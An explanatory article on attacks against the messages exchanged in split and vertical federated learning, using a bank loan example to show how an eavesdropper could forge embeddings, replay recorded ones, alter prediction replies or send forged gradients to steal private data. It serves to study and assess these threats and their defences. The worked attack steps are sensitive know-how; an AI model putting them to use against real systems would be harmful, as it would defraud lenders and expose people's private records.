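# Attacks on the messages between parties in split and vertical federated learning

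## How split and vertical models make a joint prediction

Vertical federated learning (VFL) lets organisations that hold different information about the same people train and use one model together, while each keeps its records on its own computers. Split learning, a related method, divides a single neural network in two, so that a client runs the first layers on its own data and a server runs the rest. In both, the parties exchange vectors of numbers computed from the records, and the final prediction, but never the records themselves. These messages cross a network, where a third party may have access to the link, and what that party could gain depends on what each message contains.

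In horizontal federated learning, the better-known kind, many phones hold the same sort of data about different users and jointly train a model such as a next-word predictor. As Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Vertical Federated Learning*, each phone ends training with a copy of the whole model and can predict alone, whereas a party to a vertical system has only its own piece and needs the other parties for every prediction. The parties therefore keep exchanging messages for as long as anyone uses the model.

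### One loan application, step by step

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a bank and a finance company. The bank has its customers' savings and loan records, and the finance company has records of the stocks and securities that many of the same people own. The bank would judge loan applications better with both sets of records, but privacy law limits what the firms may share, and neither wants to give away commercially valuable data.

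The firms therefore split the model between themselves and a server. Each firm is a client and runs a bottom model, a neural network that turns the firm's records on a person into a list of numbers called an embedding. The server, which Qiu and colleagues place with a neutral third party, runs the top model, which turns the combined embeddings into a prediction. Before any of this, the firms identify the customers they have in common through private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that gives both sides the shared customer IDs without exposing anyone else on either list.

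Now a customer of both firms asks the bank for a loan. The prediction starts with an ID number: as Luo, Wu and colleagues describe in *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (2020), the party that wants the answer sends out a request with the person's sample ID, and the others look up their own data for that ID. Each client then runs its bottom model. In the notation of Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Adversarial Examples for Vertical Federated Learning*, client m holds the features x_m and the bottom model f_m, and computes

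h_m = f_m(x_m)

which it uploads to the server. The server joins the embeddings of all M clients and applies the top model f_0:

p = f_0([h_1, ..., h_M])

The result p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest probability. The server sends p back to the clients.

Suppose the bank's embedding is (0.4, 1.0) and the finance company's is (0.3, −0.5). A very simple top model could multiply these four numbers by the weights 1.5, −0.8, 2.0 and 1.0, add the products to get a total s, and turn s into a probability of "approve" with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Here s = 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, so "approve" gets 0.475 and "refuse" gets 0.525, and the applicant is narrowly refused. Real embeddings are longer. *A More Secure Split* (Khan, Nguyen and Michalas, 2023), for example, used vectors of 256 and 512 numbers to classify heartbeats.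 A top model can also have many layers, but the steps are the same.

Papers differ on who receives p, and this determines which links carry the prediction. In Yao and colleagues' system, the server broadcasts it to every client. In the credit-scoring example in *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), a coordinator returns the score to both the bank and its partner. Luo and colleagues reveal it only to the party that asked for it. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that a firm that only contributes features will normally know neither the task nor the output. Qiu and colleagues had earlier argued the opposite, that some partners need the probabilities for their own decisions, and that the probabilities also help determine what each partner's data was worth and so what it earns. Both arguments are about what contracts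 would plausibly provide, and neither is backed by a count of real systems.

### Every message on the wire

Training runs the same forward steps on past customers whose outcomes the bank already knows, and then adds a return trip. Somebody has to compare the prediction with the truth. In the arrangement of Qiu and colleagues the server sends its output to the party that owns the labels, here the bank, which computes the loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong the prediction was. From the loss the server works out how to adjust the top model. It also works out, for each client, the gradient ∂ℓ/∂h_m, which tells how the loss would change if each number in that client's embedding moved a little, and sends it to that client. The client finishes the calculation with the chain rule:

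∂ℓ/∂θ_m = Σ_i (∂ℓ/∂h_(i,m)) · (∂h_(i,m)/∂θ_m)

Here θ_m stands for the parameters of the client's bottom model, and i runs over the customers in the current batch. The client receives the first factor over the network and computes the second from its own model and data. It then moves θ_m a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle repeats until training converges.

With a neutral server, the traffic in the loan example looks like this:

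| Stage | Message | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Sample ID of the applicant | Bank → the other parties |
| Prediction | Embedding h_m | Each client → server |
| Prediction | Probabilities p | Server → bank, and in some designs → every client |
| Training | Sample IDs of a batch of past customers | Party that runs the training → clients |
| Training | Embeddings for the batch | Each client → server |
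| Training | Top model's output for the batch | Server → bank, which holds the labels |
| Training | Loss, as a gradient at that output | Bank → server |
| Training | Gradient ∂ℓ/∂h_m | Server → client m |

Gradients flow only in training. Once the model is in use, the wire carries IDs, embeddings and, at most, p.

Many systems have no neutral server. In the layout that Liu and colleagues treat as standard, the party with the labels runs both the top model and its own bottom model. The software framework FATE also has the label holder build both models, while the other party builds only a bottom model. If the bank runs the top model, its own embedding never leaves its premises, and the two firms have one link between them instead of two links to a server. Liu and colleagues also describe a variant in which the label holder has no features and acts only as a central server.

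The number of links is usually small. Pang and colleagues count two participants in most real-world designs and four at most, and *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) also calls the two-party case the most common. It reports that very few VFL systems have reached real use, whereas Liu and colleagues reported significant growth in commercial projects in 2022. One reason it gives is that most VFL algorithms assume the parties' records match completely, but only 0.2% of pairs drawn from 1,000 public databases did. That figure probably overstates the difficulty for a bank, because the databases come from Wikidata, and two firms that can match customers by phone number are in a much better position.

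### One client, many clients, and the U-shape

Split learning with a single client is the same scheme with M = 1. In the version that *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) calls the simplest, a radiology centre runs a network up to a chosen "cut layer" and sends that layer's output to a server, which completes the forward pass. During backpropagation, the server returns only the gradients at the cut layer. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) writes the full network as f = f_s ∘ f_c, where the client sends z = f_c(x) and the server computes ŷ = f_s(z). *Split learning for health* also proposes a many-client version, effectively neural-network VFL, in which a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory each run a partial network on data from the same patients and send their outputs to a diagnosis server.

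Split-learning papers often use "smashed data" for what VFL papers call an embedding, as Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues do in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025). The name overstates how well the private inputs are hidden. Researchers have repeatedly reconstructed them from these vectors, and Khan and colleagues encrypt theirs for that reason.

In the two arrangements so far, the party that runs the top model during training also needs the labels, or at least the loss. Vepakomma and colleagues proposed a U-shaped arrangement for cases where the labels are sensitive, such as a patient's disease status. The client keeps the first and last layers, and the server runs only the middle ones. A prediction takes two messages. The client sends its embedding to the server, and the server sends back the output of the middle layers, from which the client computes the final result.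 Training takes four messages. In the protocol of Khan and colleagues, after the same first two, the client computes the loss and sends the server its gradient with respect to the server's output, and the server returns the gradient with respect to the client's embedding.

In a U-shaped system, the client computes the last part of the model, so the final output p never crosses the network. How well this hides the prediction depends on which layers the client keeps. In the heartbeat model of Khan and colleagues, the client's last part is only a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. A softmax preserves order, so in the unencrypted version the largest number in the server's reply identifies the predicted class. The reply would reveal much less if the client's last part included several trained layers.

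### Why the server takes embeddings on trust

When the server receives (0.3, −0.5) from the finance company, it has nothing to check the vector against. It has no securities records, because the system was designed to keep them at the finance company, and it generally has no copy of the company's bottom model. The top model accepts any vector of the right length.

Zhao and colleagues point out that the server has the advantage of receiving every client's embedding, so it could look for one that does not fit with the rest. This is difficult with only two clients. If the bank's data points to "refuse" and the finance company's to "approve", one of them may be false, or the applicant may have modest savings and a large share portfolio, which is the kind of thing the bank joined the system to find out. Qiu and colleagues go further and hold that with two parties, one of them malicious, nobody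 can determine whose features are right. The server also cannot just leave out a client it suspects, because the top model needs every embedding. Zhao and colleagues note that removing a party typically means rebuilding the whole system.

Zero-knowledge proofs, the subject of *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), offer a partial solution. A client could in principle use one to prove that it ran the agreed model on data it had committed to beforehand, without revealing the data. The proof would not establish that the data was true.

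The server needs every embedding, so it cannot make a prediction if the finance company's upload is lost. Yao and colleagues therefore let the server accept repeated queries for the same sample, up to a limit Q. Packet loss is a recognised problem in split systems, and there are other remedies. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) lists methods that maintain accuracy under severe packet loss without retransmission, though they usually require retraining the model. An honest retry would normally carry the same embedding as the first attempt, since the applicant's records have not changed. However, Yao and colleagues describe no step in which the server compares the two embeddings, and each query returns a new p, so somebody could in effect try up to Q different vectors on one applicant.

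### Adversarial examples

If the finance company's embedding in the invented example changes from (0.3, −0.5) to (0.4, −0.4), the total becomes 0.6 − 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of "approve" rises to 0.55, and the applicant gets the loan even though nothing about the applicant has changed.

An input like this is an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines it as a modified sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chooses. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too small for a person to notice. In VFL, an attacker can modify the embedding directly instead of the raw data. Both attacks happen after training, unlike poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the model during training.

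A targeted attack tries to produce one particular outcome, while an untargeted attack only tries to move the prediction away from some outcome. Yao and colleagues give a lending example of a targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the "lending" label to get a loan for an unqualified customer. If the model can only approve or refuse, the two kinds of attack are the same, because any applicant it no longer refuses is approved. They differ when the model has more than two outcomes, such as five risk grades.

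Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full model and can calculate which change works best. With the four weights above, that would be a change to the third number, which has a weight of 2.0. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees probabilities or only the final label. An attacker who sees the probability move from 0.475 to 0.49 knows that the last change went in the right direction, but one who sees only the label learns nothing from the same change, because the answer is still "refuse". Black-box methods use repeated queries to make up for what the attacker doesn't know. NIST reports that recent methods typically need under 1,000, but a server that accepted retries only to cover lost uploads would have little reason to allow anything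 near that many.

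## What an attacker on the channel can see, change and not know

A server that accepts retries relies on each upload arriving unaltered from the client. Yao and colleagues instead assume a third party on the link between a client and the server, who can access, replay and change the messages that pass. They compare this attacker to someone who opens Bob's letters to Alice and changes or re-sends them before handing them over. The bank and the finance company stay honest, so "corrupted channel" is a clearer name for an attacked link than the paper's term, "corrupted client".

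### Powers and limits

The attacker can corrupt at most C of the M channels at once. On each corrupted channel, it reads the embedding on its way up and the probabilities p on their way down. In each round, it picks a set of channels, called the corruption pattern, and attacks a batch of samples. If the results are poor, it can pick a different set for the next round.

The attacker does not know the top model, the embeddings on the other channels or the bottom models that produce them, and it has no test data in advance. It also does not need to know the bottom models on its own channels, because it changes each embedding after the client has computed it. It finds useful changes by making small changes to the embeddings and observing how p changes.

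For a sample i, let h_(i,a) be the honest embeddings on the corrupted channels, joined into one vector, and let h̃_(i,a) be what the attacker sends instead. The attacker must keep to

‖h̃_(i,a) − h_(i,a)‖_∞ ≤ β(ub_i − lb_i)

where ub_i and lb_i are the largest and smallest numbers in h_(i,a), and β lies between 0 and 1. The norm on the left is the largest change to any single number. The attacker may therefore move every number at once, as long as none moves too far.

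In the loan example, the finance company's embedding is (0.3, −0.5), which has a range of 0.8. With β = 0.3, the default in Yao and colleagues' experiments, the attacker can change each number by up to 0.24. The best forgery is then (0.54, −0.26), which raises the probability of "approve" from 0.475 to 0.65. Because this applicant was already close to the decision threshold, β = 0.05 would have been enough to change the decision.

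As written, the formula takes the range over all the corrupted embeddings together. If the attacker also controls the bank's link, which carries (0.4, 1.0), the range grows to 1.5 and the attacker can change every number by up to 0.45, so controlling a second channel allows larger changes on the first.

Yao and colleagues describe β as the budget that a simple magnitude-based detector leaves the attacker, but it only roughly represents a detector. The server never receives the honest embedding, so a real detector could not measure the change and could only check whether the received values look unusual. An embedding can stay within β and still look unusual. In *VTarbel*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that earlier attacks by participants often produced embeddings far from the normal distribution, which made them easy to detect.

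The last limit is the query budget Q, which Yao and colleagues set to 2,000 per sample.

### Two goals and one measure

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label y_v and tries to make the model assign it to samples that would otherwise have received a different label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker picks a label y_u and tries to make the model assign any other label to samples that would otherwise have received y_u. The usual untargeted attack, which tries to make the model wrong, is the special case where y_u is the true label.

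The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked samples that end up where the attacker wanted them. For s attacked samples,

targeted: ASR = (1/s) · Σ_i 1(ŷ(p_i) = y_v)

untargeted: ASR = (1/s) · Σ_i 1(ŷ(p_i) ≠ y_u)

Here ŷ(p_i) is the predicted label for sample i, and 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. (A later formula in the paper repeats the targeted condition for the untargeted attack, which looks like a misprint.)

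Suppose the model would refuse 60 of 100 applicants, and the attacker gets 45 of those 60 approved. The ASR is 45/60, or 75%. It excludes the 40 applicants who would have been approved anyway; counting them as successes would raise it to 85%. The ASR also does not depend on whether the original prediction was right, so getting a loan approved for an applicant the model wrongly refused still counts as a success.

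### Where the attacker and its budget come from

In network security, someone who secretly alters messages between two honest parties has long been called a man in the middle. *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks against Machine Learning Classifiers via Malicious Generative Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) applies the idea to neural networks, for example in a factory where cameras send pictures to a classifier that looks for faulty products.

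Yao and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as a source for their attacker, but that paper argues that attacks built on repeated queries do not suit a man in the middle, who would have trouble collecting the model's outputs beforehand and might set off an alarm. Wang and colleagues instead trained a generative network in advance to turn each passing image into an adversarial one in a single step. This takes more preparation, because the attacker needs training data similar to the model's own. When it does not know the victim's encoder, it must also calibrate its network by querying that encoder first, which Wang and colleagues consider feasible because it attacks "as an insider". Yao and colleagues' attacker needs neither the similar data nor the calibration, but it relies on the server continuing to answer its queries.

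The limit on channels comes from control engineering, where sensors, such as those in a water plant, report to a controller over a network. Altering those reports is called false-data injection. According to *Design of false data injection attack on distributed process estimation* (2021), the attacker either breaks the cryptography of the data packets or tampers with the sensor, for instance by putting a heater near a thermometer.

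Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, described such attackers by how much they know about the system, which channels they can read and which they can alter. Yao and colleagues' attacker starts with no knowledge of the model and can read and alter the same C channels, whereas Teixeira and colleagues allow the readable and alterable channels to differ. Yao and colleagues' model therefore does not cover an attacker who can read every link but alter only one, and who would be better informed than their attacker with C = 1.

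Yao and colleagues justify C by the attacker's limited computing power and bandwidth. *Integrating Security in Resource-Constrained Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lesi, Jovanov and Pajic, 2018), one of the papers they cite for this, gives the claim little support because the limited resources in it are the defender's. On a small processor, signing one sensor reading took about 100 microseconds, while the control calculation took about 5. The attacker in Lesi and colleagues has unlimited computing power, full knowledge of the system and, by default, control of every sensor's messages. A cap on the number of compromised sensors is optional.

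C is therefore an assumption about the attacker, and nothing in a VFL system enforces it. Computing power and bandwidth are also unlikely to limit an attacker. An embedding of 512 numbers takes about 2 kilobytes, so 2,000 altered copies come to only 4 megabytes. Access is probably harder to get, because the links may run through different companies' networks. But all the links end at the server, so whoever controls the router in front of it may control all M. Severi, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about horizontal systems in *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning*, noting that a router may be harder to compromise than other targets but can carry many clients' traffic.

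A small C is also hard to reconcile with an attacker that can change channels between rounds, because the attacker needs access to every link it might switch to. A defender should not count on C being smaller than M. In the common two-party layout with a single link, C and M are both 1, so the distinction does not matter.

### Can the attacker read the embeddings?

An attacker has to see a number to change it by 0.24, and the first step is getting onto the network path between the parties. Severi and colleagues list several ways to do this, including compromising routers and BGP hijacking, in which someone falsely announces Internet routes so that traffic passes through their own network.

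Encryption limits what most of these attackers can do. Severi and colleagues describe encrypted links, such as HTTPS or IPSec, as typical in federated learning. They study unencrypted traffic only to find the maximum possible damage, and do not expect it in practice. With encryption, their attacker can work out which clients are taking part but not what they send. They study horizontal learning, but the same protocols protect a link between a bank and a server. An attacker without the keys could not make the controlled changes that Yao and colleagues describe.

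Small devices are a more plausible target. *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference* (Yousefi and Debroy, 2026) studies cameras and similar devices that run the first layers of a network and send the result to a nearby server, often over unsecured wireless links or through intermediate devices. Yousefi and Debroy argue that such devices lack the energy for conventional security mechanisms. However, their examples are fully homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, which let parties compute on hidden data and require far more resources than encrypting a link. The signing times in Lesi and colleagues are better evidence that even basic protection can be slow on very small hardware.

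An attacker can also get around encryption by breaking into a machine at one end. *Aegis* (2021), a study of verification for VFL, describes a malicious process on a party's computer that pretends to be a client of the FATE framework and uses the channel between the parties. *Aegis* classes this as an insider attack. Someone with that access could probably do much more than edit messages in transit.

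### Can it see the probabilities?

Yao and colleagues' server broadcasts p to every client, so an attacker can read it from any one corrupted channel. Some split systems also return detailed output. In *Position Matters* (2026), a study of split image models, the cloud sends back logits, the raw scores from which a softmax computes probabilities. These would guide an attacker just as well as p.

Other systems expose less to the attacker. *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025) notes that in collaborative inference the output either returns to the device or stays in the cloud, and that the attacker gets no feedback if it stays in the cloud. If only the party that made the request receives p, the attacker must have access to that party's link to see p. If the bank runs the top model and keeps the answer, there may be no link that carries p. The U-shaped arrangement also keeps the final output off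 the network.

Tan and colleagues consider access to probabilities unrealistic in VFL. In their system, the other parties receive only the predicted label, or a rejection notice if a detector has flagged the sample. Yao and colleagues' method would not work there, because labels alone do not show whether the attacker is getting closer to its goal. The attacker in Tan and colleagues' work needs only labels, but it is a participant that trains a substitute model on its own features. A channel attacker might try to train one on intercepted embeddings, but Yao and colleagues did not test this.

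### Can it ask 2,000 times?

This is the hardest condition to meet. Lost uploads alone would not justify so many retries, because even if half of all attempts failed, ten tries would leave fewer than one sample in a thousand unanswered. A server could also resend a prediction it has already made instead of recomputing it.

Yao and colleagues' formulas hold the embeddings on the uncorrupted channels fixed from one query to the next. This works if the server stores those embeddings or the other clients resend the same ones each time. It fails if a client adds fresh random noise for privacy, or if its data changes between queries, as sensor readings often do.

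Repeated queries also leave traces, because the server broadcasts every prediction. A client on an uncorrupted channel could receive up to 2,000 slightly different predictions about one applicant. On the credit-card dataset that Yao and colleagues used, a round covers 32 people and could therefore take up to 64,000 queries, although the attack stops on each person once it succeeds. Someone may also be paying for these queries. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025) describes a setting in which a party that detects tampering can stop the joint inference and reclaim its costs.

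Liu and Jiang make the strongest objection in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, where they say that a large query budget is costly and "inevitably alerts the service provider". They are criticising an earlier attack by a participant, and "inevitably" is too strong for a server that doesn't count queries. But the objection applies at least as well to an outsider, who has no legitimate reason to send any queries. A large query budget is realistic against a system that stores embeddings, allows many retries and does not monitor them, but it is not clear how many such systems exist.

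### Can it finish in time?

The attacker must find a forgery before somebody acts on the honest prediction. If each query takes 50 milliseconds, 2,000 in a row take 100 seconds. The attacker can send some queries in parallel, but it needs the answers to one group before choosing the next.

A shop waiting for a card payment would notice a delay of 100 seconds, but a bank that decides on loans overnight would not. Industrial control is stricter still, because in Lesi and colleagues' systems each reading has to arrive and be processed within a fixed sampling period. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* raises the same problem for a dishonest participant, whose tampering can congest the queue of requests if it takes too long.

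Wang and colleagues avoided optimising each image separately partly because it is slow. In their tests, one well-known method of that kind took 58 to 78 seconds per image, even with full access to the classifier, while their pre-trained network took less than half a millisecond.

A setting that meets one of these conditions also often fails another. Unprotected links are most plausible among small wireless devices, but those often handle data that changes by the second and need quick answers. A bank's records stay unchanged long enough for thousands of queries, but a bank is likely to encrypt its links. Yao and colleagues' attack fits best between these two cases, such as in a system that classifies stored satellite images from several sensors over a poorly secured network.

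### Who else assumes this attacker?

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly assumes that the attacker is one of the parties rather than someone on the channel between them. Shabbir and colleagues' survey of split learning lists only clients and servers as adversaries. The attacker in *Position Matters* is the cloud, which only reads. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) assumes that all parties are authenticated and follow the protocol, and considers what curious servers might infer. *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization* (2025) considers an attacker who intercepts traffic, but only to reconstruct the private inputs.

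Yousefi and Debroy come closest to adopting the model. Their attacker intercepts and changes the features that a device sends to a server, without knowing the network, the layer at which it is split or the original input. The attacker first watches the traffic and trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses data and then rebuilds it) on the features it collects, then uses it to blend each new set of features with another. There is only one link, so the attacker has no choice of channels, and it doesn't refine its changes through repeated queries.

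The blending may account for little of the high success rates reported. With the blending strength set to zero, the attacker only compresses and rebuilds the features, yet at the earliest split tested this gave success rates of 83% on one image classifier, AlexNet, and 97% on another, MobileNet. An attacker that only wants wrong answers may therefore need very little skill. Getting one particular applicant approved is harder, and these figures give little evidence of whether an attacker could do it.

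## Replaying old embeddings, changing replies and dropping messages

An attacker can sometimes get a chosen applicant approved simply by replaying a message it has already seen have that effect. This takes no optimisation, and neither does changing the server's reply or dropping a message.

"Replay" has two meanings in this field. In Yao and colleagues' attack, it amounts to submitting the current applicant again to get another answer. Qiu and colleagues use "replay attack" to mean replacing the applicant's embedding with one recorded earlier from a different person.

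### Asking again about the same applicant

Resubmitting an unchanged embedding usually gains the attacker nothing, because the server computes the same p again. Resubmitting helps only if the attacker alters the embedding between attempts, as in the next section, or if the server adds random noise to its answers to protect privacy.

*PRIVEE* (2025) analyses a defence of the second kind. The server hides the true probability c_j of class j and, on query t, releases

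p_j^(t) = c_j(1 + σu_j^(t)) − 2/K

Here K is the number of classes, σ is a public noise setting, and u_j^(t) is a fresh random number from an interval [L_j, U_j] of width 1/K. The interval depends on the class's rank, which the released scores preserve, so the attacker can work out L_j. After T queries it takes the smallest released value, where u_j must have been close to L_j, and solves for the true probability:

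c_j ≈ (min_t p_j^(t) + 2/K) / (1 + σL_j)

The smallest of T draws lies on average 1/(K(T + 1)) above L_j, which is only 0.005 for two classes and 99 queries. The adversary in this analysis knows the noise settings and can resubmit an input. A channel attacker can also resubmit an input wherever the server accepts retries. The server would prevent this attack by resending its first noisy answer.

In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, the party that wants predictions pays the data supplier per sample. Replaying the bank's request, rather than a client's upload, could therefore also increase the bank's bill.

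### Substituting an embedding that worked before

In Qiu and colleagues' replay attack, the attacker is an insider that supplies features, such as the finance company. It runs its bottom model on many customers and checks the probabilities that come back. It stores its embeddings for customers whom the model places in the target class with high confidence, for example above 0.9. When the model is about to score the chosen applicant, the attacker uploads a stored embedding instead of the applicant's own. The attack needs no trial queries on the applicant, which is useful because people can often apply for a loan only once in a given period, as Qiu and colleagues note.

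Suppose the stored embedding is (0.9, 0.2). In the loan example it replaces (0.3, −0.5), so the total becomes 0.6 − 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 1.8 and the probability of "approve" rises from 0.475 to 0.86. The embedding's two numbers change by 0.6 and 0.7, far more than the 0.24 that a perturbation budget of β = 0.3 allows. But a detector that checks whether embeddings look normal would be unlikely to flag this one, because an honest bottom model computed it from a real customer's records.

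Qiu and colleagues released these experiments as a preprint in 2022 and published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in May 2026. They used eight public datasets and mostly two parties, one of them the attacker. To vary the attacker's importance, they gave it between 10% and 90% of the features. Depending on the dataset, these were some of the columns of a table, some of the words of a film review or a vertical slice of each picture. They tried to move samples from one fixed class to another and averaged the success rate over ten adversarial embeddings.

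When the attacker had behaved honestly during training, replay worked mostly when the attacker held more than 50% of the features. Replay was also more reliable with two classes than with many. Qiu and colleagues suggest that with many classes, a feature typical of one class may also matter for others, so a replayed embedding can produce a wrong answer other than the one the attacker wanted.

In further tests, the attacker also poisoned training by adding a fixed noise pattern to its embeddings for 1% of the target class, to make the top model more sensitive to the attacker's embeddings. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this raised replay's success rate from 30% to 47% when each party held half of every picture.

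The most striking contrast comes from a dataset of Android apps, again with poisoned training. One party held a table of each app's permissions and the other held its written description. Replay succeeded 100% of the time from the table side and 22.05% from the text side. The noise pattern alone, with no stored embedding, succeeded 0.93% of the time from the table side and 15.02% from the text side. The stored embeddings therefore accounted for nearly all of the attack's success on the table side but added little on the text side, where the data mattered less to the classification.

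The 50% threshold is also specific to two parties. When Qiu and colleagues held the attacker's share at 10% and divided the rest among more parties, their attacks became more successful, probably because a single honest party no longer dominated the prediction. The attacks' success depends on how heavily the top model relies on the attacker's embedding compared with the others.

Zhao and colleagues later retested Qiu and colleagues' method on datasets with more natural divisions between parties. Its success rate ranged from 96.30% on a dataset with two classes to 7.82% on one with 18. The method's name covers several attacks, so these results are only indirect evidence about replay, but they fit the finding that more classes make attacks harder.

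### What a channel attacker could copy

A channel attacker has no customer records or bottom model, but in Yao and colleagues' system it can see the embedding and p, the two things the insider relied on. It can store each embedding with its p, keep the embeddings that received a high probability of "approve", and later substitute one of them for the applicant's own embedding.

The attacker first has to recognise the applicant's message. Sample IDs also cross the network, but in *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* they are cryptographic tokens computed from something like an account number. If the computation uses no secret key, an attacker who knows the account number and the formatting rules can compute the same token.

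Choosing a good recording is harder, because p depends on every party's data. A customer might have the bank embedding (2.0, 0.1) and the finance embedding (0.1, −0.6). The total is 2.52 and "approve" gets a probability of 0.93, but only because of the bank's data. Replaying (0.1, −0.6) for the original applicant would lower the probability from 0.475 to 0.35. An attacker with many recordings could reduce this risk by choosing an embedding typical of approved customers.

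An attacker who controls every link doesn't have this problem, because it can replay the approved customer's complete set of embeddings, and a deterministic top model will return exactly the p it returned for that customer. If the attacker controls only some of the links, success again depends on how much the top model relies on the embeddings they carry.

Without access to p, the attacker needs another way to learn which recordings led to approval, such as personally knowing one approved customer. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies an insider with similarly little information, only one labelled example per class. This insider follows the rules during training and records its own embeddings. It then groups them into clusters, finds the centre of the target class's cluster, multiplies it by an amplification factor, adds random variation and uploads the result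 in place of an honest embedding.

On CINIC-10, another ten-class image dataset, this succeeded every time when the attacker was the only party supplying features, 78% of the time when it was one of eight, and 54% when it was one of 32. The first result is unsurprising because the attacker controlled everything that entered the top model. The other two depend partly on amplifying the embedding, which a plain replay doesn't do and which can make the embedding easier to detect.

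Recorded embeddings are much less informative without the outcomes. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) disputes the common assumption that a well-trained bottom model's embeddings map strongly to the labels. Results from Liu, Lou and colleagues partly support this doubt, because their attacker inferred the right label only about 21% of the time on CIFAR-10. With four feature-supplying parties, it still succeeded in 85% of its attacks, because it needed a good embedding for the target class rather than a correct label for every customer.

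Recorded embeddings also go out of date. The bottom model changes throughout training, so an early embedding may have a different effect on the finished top model. The best time to record is after training ends, though any later retraining could make those recordings outdated too.

Encrypting the embeddings themselves does not necessarily prevent replay. In *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning* (2021), an insider swaps one sample's encrypted result for another's during training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that this requires no decryption. A channel attacker could do the same with a recorded ciphertext if nothing linked it to a particular sample and moment. Timestamps and sequence numbers are meant to provide that link.

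An attacker that can alter the bank's request might not need a recording. It could replace the applicant's ID with that of a wealthy customer, and the finance company would then honestly compute a fresh embedding for the wrong person.

### Changing the answer on its way back

If the bank learns the result from a message, the easiest attack is to edit that message. The server sends (0.475, 0.525), the attacker changes it to (0.55, 0.45), and the bank reads "approve". The attacker can choose any answer and needs no knowledge of the model.

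Yao and colleagues' attacker can change replies, but their method only reads them and makes all its changes to the embeddings. Changing the embeddings is harder but preferable, because an altered reply misleads only the client that reads it. The server and every client on an uncorrupted link still have the original prediction. If the server pays out the loan itself, the altered reply achieves nothing. If the bank pays, the money may be gone before anyone compares the two records, but a later audit would find the mismatch. An altered embedding makes the server compute the wrong prediction, so all the records match.

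The harm therefore depends on who acts on which copy:

| Arrangement | Effect of altering the message to the bank |
|---|---|
| Neutral server predicts, bank decides | The bank acts on the false answer |
| Neutral server predicts and acts | The bank is misinformed, but the decision stands |
| Bank runs the top model itself | No reply carries the decision |
| U-shaped system, client decides | The client computes its result from false inputs |

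The bank in the third arrangement may still depend on a message that an attacker could alter. In *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning*, a coordinator joins the two parties' embeddings and forwards them to the party that makes the prediction. An attacker on that link could alter both embeddings. The bank could detect changes to its own embedding by comparing it with what it sent, but it couldn't check the finance company's embedding this way.

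### Forged gradients during training

During training, the server's replies include gradients, which a client can't check because it has neither the labels nor the top model. Suppose the applicant from the loan example is a past customer whom the bank should have refused. With the usual logarithmic loss, the finance company's gradient is 0.475 × (2.0, 1.0) = (0.95, 0.475), so the client adjusts its bottom model to lower both numbers in the embedding. If an attacker reverses the signs of the gradient, the client raises both numbers instead, which makes a bad risk look more like a good one.

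In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) used forged gradients to steal private data. Their attacker is a malicious server in split learning. Someone on the channel might be able to do something similar, but the paper does not test this.

The server abandons the agreed task and trains three networks on public data of the same general type as the client's, such as other photographs of faces. A pilot network turns the public images into embeddings, and an inverse network learns to turn those embeddings back into images. A third network, the discriminator D, learns to give high scores to the pilot's embeddings and low scores to the client's. The server then sends the client gradients of the loss

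log(1 − D(f(x)))

where f is the client's network and x is its private data. By reducing this loss, the client unknowingly changes f until its embeddings resemble the pilot's. The inverse network can then convert them into approximate copies of the private images.

This took about 1,000 training iterations for handwritten digits and 3,000 for celebrity faces. Using a different collection of faces as the public data made almost no difference. With a classifier in place of the inverse network, the server inferred a person's recorded gender with over 90% accuracy.

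The attack doesn't need the real top model, the labels or the client's architecture. A channel attacker that could read one client's embeddings and replace its gradients throughout training would have much of the access it requires. However, Pasquini and colleagues' server also decides when training stops and tells the clients how well the model is doing. A channel attacker would still face an honest server, which might notice that the real loss was not falling as expected. The attacker would also have to compute a forged gradient for every batch without causing a suspicious delay. The experiments used images, so it is unclear how well the method would work on bank records.

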